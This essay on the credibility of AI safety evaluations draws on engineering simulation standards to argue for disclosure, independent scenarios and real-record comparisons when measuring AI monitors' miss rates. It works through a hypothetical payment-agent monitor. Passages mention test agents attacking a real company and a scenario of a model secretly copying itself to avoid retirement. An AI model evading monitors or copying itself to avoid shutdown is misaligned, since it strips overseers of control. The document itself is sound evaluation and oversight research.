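Someone told that a monitor's miss rate is between 5% and 50% still has to decide whether to rely on the monitor. Engineers in other fields face the same problem when a safety decision depends on a simulation, and their standards require more evidence for more important decisions.

### Simulation standards in other fields

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. Its users first state the question they want the simulation to help answer and the exact role it will play. They then rate the risk by model influence (how much the decision depends on the simulation rather than on other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could do). A higher risk requires stronger evidence that the simulation is credible.

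Suppose a company tests a monitor for an agent that pays suppliers. A modest test is enough if an employee still approves every payment, because the test then has little influence. If the company wants to drop the approval step because of the test, it needs much better evidence, especially if the payments are large.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance builds on V&V 40. It treats a model's agreement with the data developers used to tune it and its agreement with independent data as different kinds of evidence. A holdout check makes a similar distinction.

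NASA wrote its simulation standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had estimated the damage from a piece of foam with a program tested only on pieces hundreds of times smaller. The 2008 version of the standard scores a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including its validation and the origin of its inputs. For validation, agreement with another simulation earns at most a 2, so agreement between two scenario generators would earn no more than that. A 4 requires agreement with data from the real system.

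The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles let manufacturers do part of their safety testing in simulation if they document where the simulation's data came from and compare its results with physical tests.

Testers of AI agents can't adopt these standards unchanged. Engineers can usually write down the equations a simulation should solve and check that the code solves them, but there are no such equations for a language model playing a supplier. The American guidance also excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. Testers can still match the evidence to the decision, but they have to rely more on comparing the simulator with reality because they can check so little inside it.

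### Rules for AI evaluations

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts as choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and reporting the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one of NIST's later drafts, a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests.

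The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on the January draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That paper advises evaluators to check how a test was made, match real conditions as far as practical, and compare automated scoring with human judgments on a representative sample. But its guidance is for people who use existing tests, mostly of capabilities, and doesn't cover tests of agents or of how likely a model is to misbehave.

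The same document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity (results that hold under real conditions) and reproducibility. A circular test would fail the external validity requirement, but only if somebody noticed the circularity.

In a report on statistical methods, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If a generator wrote the items, that wider population may include only items the generator would write.

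Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025, after finding serious faults in popular tests of agents. For example, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time on the airline tasks in τ-bench, because in some tasks the right outcome was to change nothing. The checklist covers the validity of tasks and grading and the quality of reporting. It mainly addresses faulty tasks and grading, not who wrote the scenarios.

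In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose a checklist on which test designers state whether prompts came from real user logs, researchers, language models or crowdworkers, and report how they validated any synthetic ones. The checklist is an academic proposal and is not binding.

Yu and colleagues based the checklist on a review of 210 safety tests. They found that 170 looked only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and that only 72 clearly documented what they left out. Just two looked for risks nobody had foreseen. One of those was the model-written collection by Perez and colleagues, so generated tests can be good for discovering such risks.

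Yu and colleagues also recommend multiplying a model's failure rate by how often real users make that kind of request. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones. Multiplying the failure rates by the shares of such requests in WildChat gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints 120 for the second figure, which doesn't match its inputs.) This adjusts for how common each kind of request is, but language models wrote most of the test's prompts, and the multiplication can't correct for differences between those prompts and what people type.

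### Six requirements

Six requirements would address the main failures found so far. Some appear in existing documents, and the evidence from earlier sections supports the rest.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose who or what wrote, acted in, labelled and filtered the scenarios | Readers cannot see that the parts share assumptions | Partly in the checklist by Yu and colleagues, which covers the source of prompts and the version of the judge |
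| Keep a held-out set from an independent source | The test lacks the same kinds of harm as the monitor's training | Existing rules cover leaks; the independent source is inferred |
| Repeat the test with another generator | The score reflects one generator's habits | Inferred |
| Compare scenarios with real records on summaries fixed in advance | Scenarios only seem realistic, or developers choose flattering comparisons | The comparison is in simulation standards; fixing the summaries is inferred |
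| Freeze forecasts and score them after release | Developers explain away a wrong prediction | Inferred |
| Limit each claim to what the evidence supports | A test score passes for a rate in deployment | In the checklist by Yu and colleagues and in simulation standards |

Every published result should include disclosure and limit its claims, which is nearly enough to support a claim that a failure can happen. Anyone who uses a test to choose between monitors should also have an independent set and a second generator. A company that wants to reduce human oversight because of a measured miss rate should meet all six requirements.

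A testbed should disclose how models were used to make it, as *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper describes a system that writes exam questions about data such as heart recordings and share prices. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the question templates, so the researchers excluded Anthropic's models from the exam. Code computed the answers from real data, and the model that checked the templates looked only for simple faults such as ambiguity.

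The models used to build the exam were not fully separate from those tested on it. GPT-4o suggested topics, checked the templates, helped to filter them and was then tested. The filter removed any template on which the weaker GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o, which would tend to remove questions on which GPT-4o did unusually badly. Any advantage this gave GPT-4o was not enough to lift it above fifth out of six. Readers can check for such an advantage only because Gwiazda and colleagues listed every model's role.

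A testbed should include an independent set of scenarios, written by people who have not seen the developers' taxonomy or taken from real incidents. Developers can easily mislabel a set as independent. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on a tool that blocks unsafe actions by agents, describes 630 of its scenarios as independently constructed because they were generated separately from the tool's rules. That prevents direct copying, but the rules and the scenarios can still have the same gaps.

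Testers have to repeat the evaluation with a second generator and check whether the result that people will rely on changes. Gwiazda and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek V3.2 and found that a panel of models rated the new questions about as highly as the old ones. They did not report whether the tested models' exam scores changed, which someone choosing a model would need to know. For a monitor, testers should compare miss rates between the two sets of scenarios, and the second generator should preferably work from its own taxonomy.

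**Real records.** Many researchers ask people whether scenarios seem realistic. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, 100 participants rated scenarios on qualities such as plausibility and naturalness. Testers can avoid relying on impressions by comparing the number of steps or tool errors in the scenarios with the number in real logs. If they have matched real cases, they can also use them to statistically adjust the miss rate measured in simulation.

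Before release, developers should record a fixed forecast of what they will see in deployment, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4. The forecast can cover the monitor as well as the agent, for example how many alarms the monitor will raise and how many of them reviewers will confirm.

In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) are unusually frank about the limits of their tests. PerceptFence is a program for removing passwords and personal data from a shared screen before an AI assistant reads it. It handled all 11 cases they wrote by hand, but they present this result only as a check that the program follows its own rules.

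They then generated 9,600 cases in which secrets were disguised, for instance with lookalike letters or a different encoding. The program neutralised 39.8% of them. The designers had said beforehand that it had no rule for six of the 11 kinds of disguise. They later added rules and tested the new version on pictures of realistic screens, where it removed 91.8% of 968 readable secrets. That version neutralised only 41.9% of a sample of the disguised cases, so either number alone would be misleading.

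Negi and Beshane list "residual generative circularity" among the threats to their results because they wrote the program, the case templates and the scoring software themselves. They say only an outside team or an outside collection of cases could fix this. They also disclose that they changed the test protocol after seeing the first results, because a bug had made one kind of disguise look completely solved. The new version did better on three types of screen they had held out (97.4%) than on the types they had used in development (87.5%). But they had designed all of these types, so this is not a test on an independent source.

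### From first report to corrected claim

The company whose agent pays suppliers might report, based on 10,000 generated scenarios, that its monitor catches 96% of harmful payments, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. It might then propose to stop having employees approve payments.

Disclosure shows that one language model wrote the scenarios, played the suppliers and labelled the outcomes, and that a filter discarded 2,000 scenarios because their labels were unclear. Experts label a random 200 of the discarded scenarios and find 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor caught 60. The discarded scenarios therefore probably include about 1,000 harmful ones, of which the monitor caught about 600. It also caught 9,600 of the 10,000 harmful scenarios that were kept, so its overall catch rate is about 10,200/11,000, or 92.7%.

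The monitor catches 88% of 2,000 harmful scenarios produced by a second generator with its own taxonomy. It catches 84 of 120 cases, or 70%, staged by fraud investigators who have not seen either taxonomy.

The company also has records of 500 real tasks from a trial in which employees approved every payment. Before looking at them, its auditors choose three measures to compare: the number of steps, the share of tasks with a tool error, and how often a supplier changes a request halfway through. The typical real task has 40 steps, compared with 12 for the typical generated one. When the company lengthens its scenarios to match, the monitor's catch rate falls to 85%. Because the company has now used the 500 records to adjust the generator, the next comparison needs new ones.

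The company forecasts that in the first 100,000 payments the monitor will raise 200 alarms, half of them justified. It keeps the approval step for now. After three months there have been 900 alarms, and reviewers have confirmed 90. The number of justified alarms is close to the forecast, but there are about eight times as many false alarms as expected. The scenarios evidently contained too few payments that were odd but harmless.

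Alarms don't show what the monitor missed, so reviewers check 3,000 random payments that it did not flag and find none that are harmful. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.1% of unflagged payments could still be harmful, or about 96 of the 96,100 unchecked ones. The catch rate could then be as low as 90/(90 + 96), or 48%.

| Evidence | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| First generator, filtered scenarios | 96% |
| First generator, discarded scenarios included | 92.7% |
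| First generator, scenarios as long as real tasks | 85% |
| Second generator | 88% |
| Cases staged by investigators | 70% (95% interval 62–78%) |
| First three months of deployment | 48–100% |

The corrected claim is that the monitor catches most harmful payments of the kinds tested, does worse on long tasks and on cases written by outside experts, and has an uncertain catch rate in deployment. This supports running the monitor alongside human approval but is a poor reason to abolish approval. If the company's reviewers checked 30,000 unflagged payments and again found no harm, the lower limit on the catch rate in deployment would rise from 48% to about 93%.

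### Cost

A small research group could not afford to check 30,000 payments. However, the requirements that apply to everybody are the cheapest to meet. Listing which model did what takes an afternoon. A second generator need not cost much, since Gwiazda and colleagues spent about $0.09 on each question template that passed their checks. Outside experts and real records cost far more, but only people making weighty claims would need them. A group that can't pay for them can still publish a failure it has found, or a comparison with clear limits.

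Yu and colleagues acknowledge that demanding requirements could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. Shared sets of real incidents would help, since many groups could use a set that one organisation had paid for.

### Private records

Outsiders usually can't see deployment records, so a company could choose a favourable sample or misreport the comparison. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing the summaries and the sampling rule themselves and having the company run the calculation under supervision. They can publish only the totals, so that no one's conversations are made public.

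Forecasts can also stay private until they are scored. Negi and Beshane recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of their software before its final test, so any later change would be detectable. A company could likewise publish a forecast's fingerprint and reveal the forecast itself after release. The fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the forecast, but an auditor would still have to confirm the outcomes. If a company allows no access at all, outsiders should treat its deployment figures as unconfirmed.

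### Test secrecy

If testers publish their scenarios, developers can train on them, and agents may learn to recognise them. But testers can keep the scenarios secret and still disclose who wrote and labelled them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

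Keeping scenarios secret prevents leaks but not circularity, and it means fewer people can notice missing kinds of harm. Testers should therefore show the whole set to a few outside experts under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old scenarios after replacing them.

### Containment and realism

A realistic testbed can be dangerous. In the July 2026 incident, agents in a test attacked a real company. According to PYMNTS, this strengthened calls for test environments closer to real conditions. More realism without better containment would make another such incident more likely.

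In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices cover technical controls, watching for unexpected activity, validating the monitors and shutting agents down. After an incident, the guidance recommends that testers verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume.

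Testers can get much of the useful realism without live services. They can run real software on an isolated network, replay old records and use fake money. They should test the isolation separately, before putting any capable agent on the network. An isolated test can't show how outside services or their users would respond, so testers shouldn't make claims about those responses until they have run a carefully limited deployment.

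### Described scenarios and real actions

The requirements so far assume that the agent can act in the test. In many safety tests, testers only describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor predictors of what agents do. Testers who rely on them have to assume that a model's answers match its behaviour once it has tools and other supporting software, and that its behaviour in one situation carries over to others.

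Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption and describe how an agent differs from a model answering a question in its inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. An agent at work might have to gather the same facts from an email about a software update, mixed in with lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office chat. Nobody would point out that copying itself was an option, and the agent would have to run a series of commands to do it.

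They concede that their case is preliminary and that whether answers predict behaviour is an open empirical question. Questionnaires can also serve other purposes, such as testing whether a model can predict people's moral judgments. But a developer who wants to use answers as evidence about an agent should first show that the model's answers match its behaviour, by giving the same model both the questionnaire and a working version of the situations it describes.

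Letting the agent act solves only part of the problem. A generated testbed may provide working tools and still put every important fact in a short, tidy briefing, as a questionnaire does. A monitor tested there would never have to find the one suspicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones. Evaluators could detect this flaw by comparing the length and clutter of the agent's inputs with those of real records.
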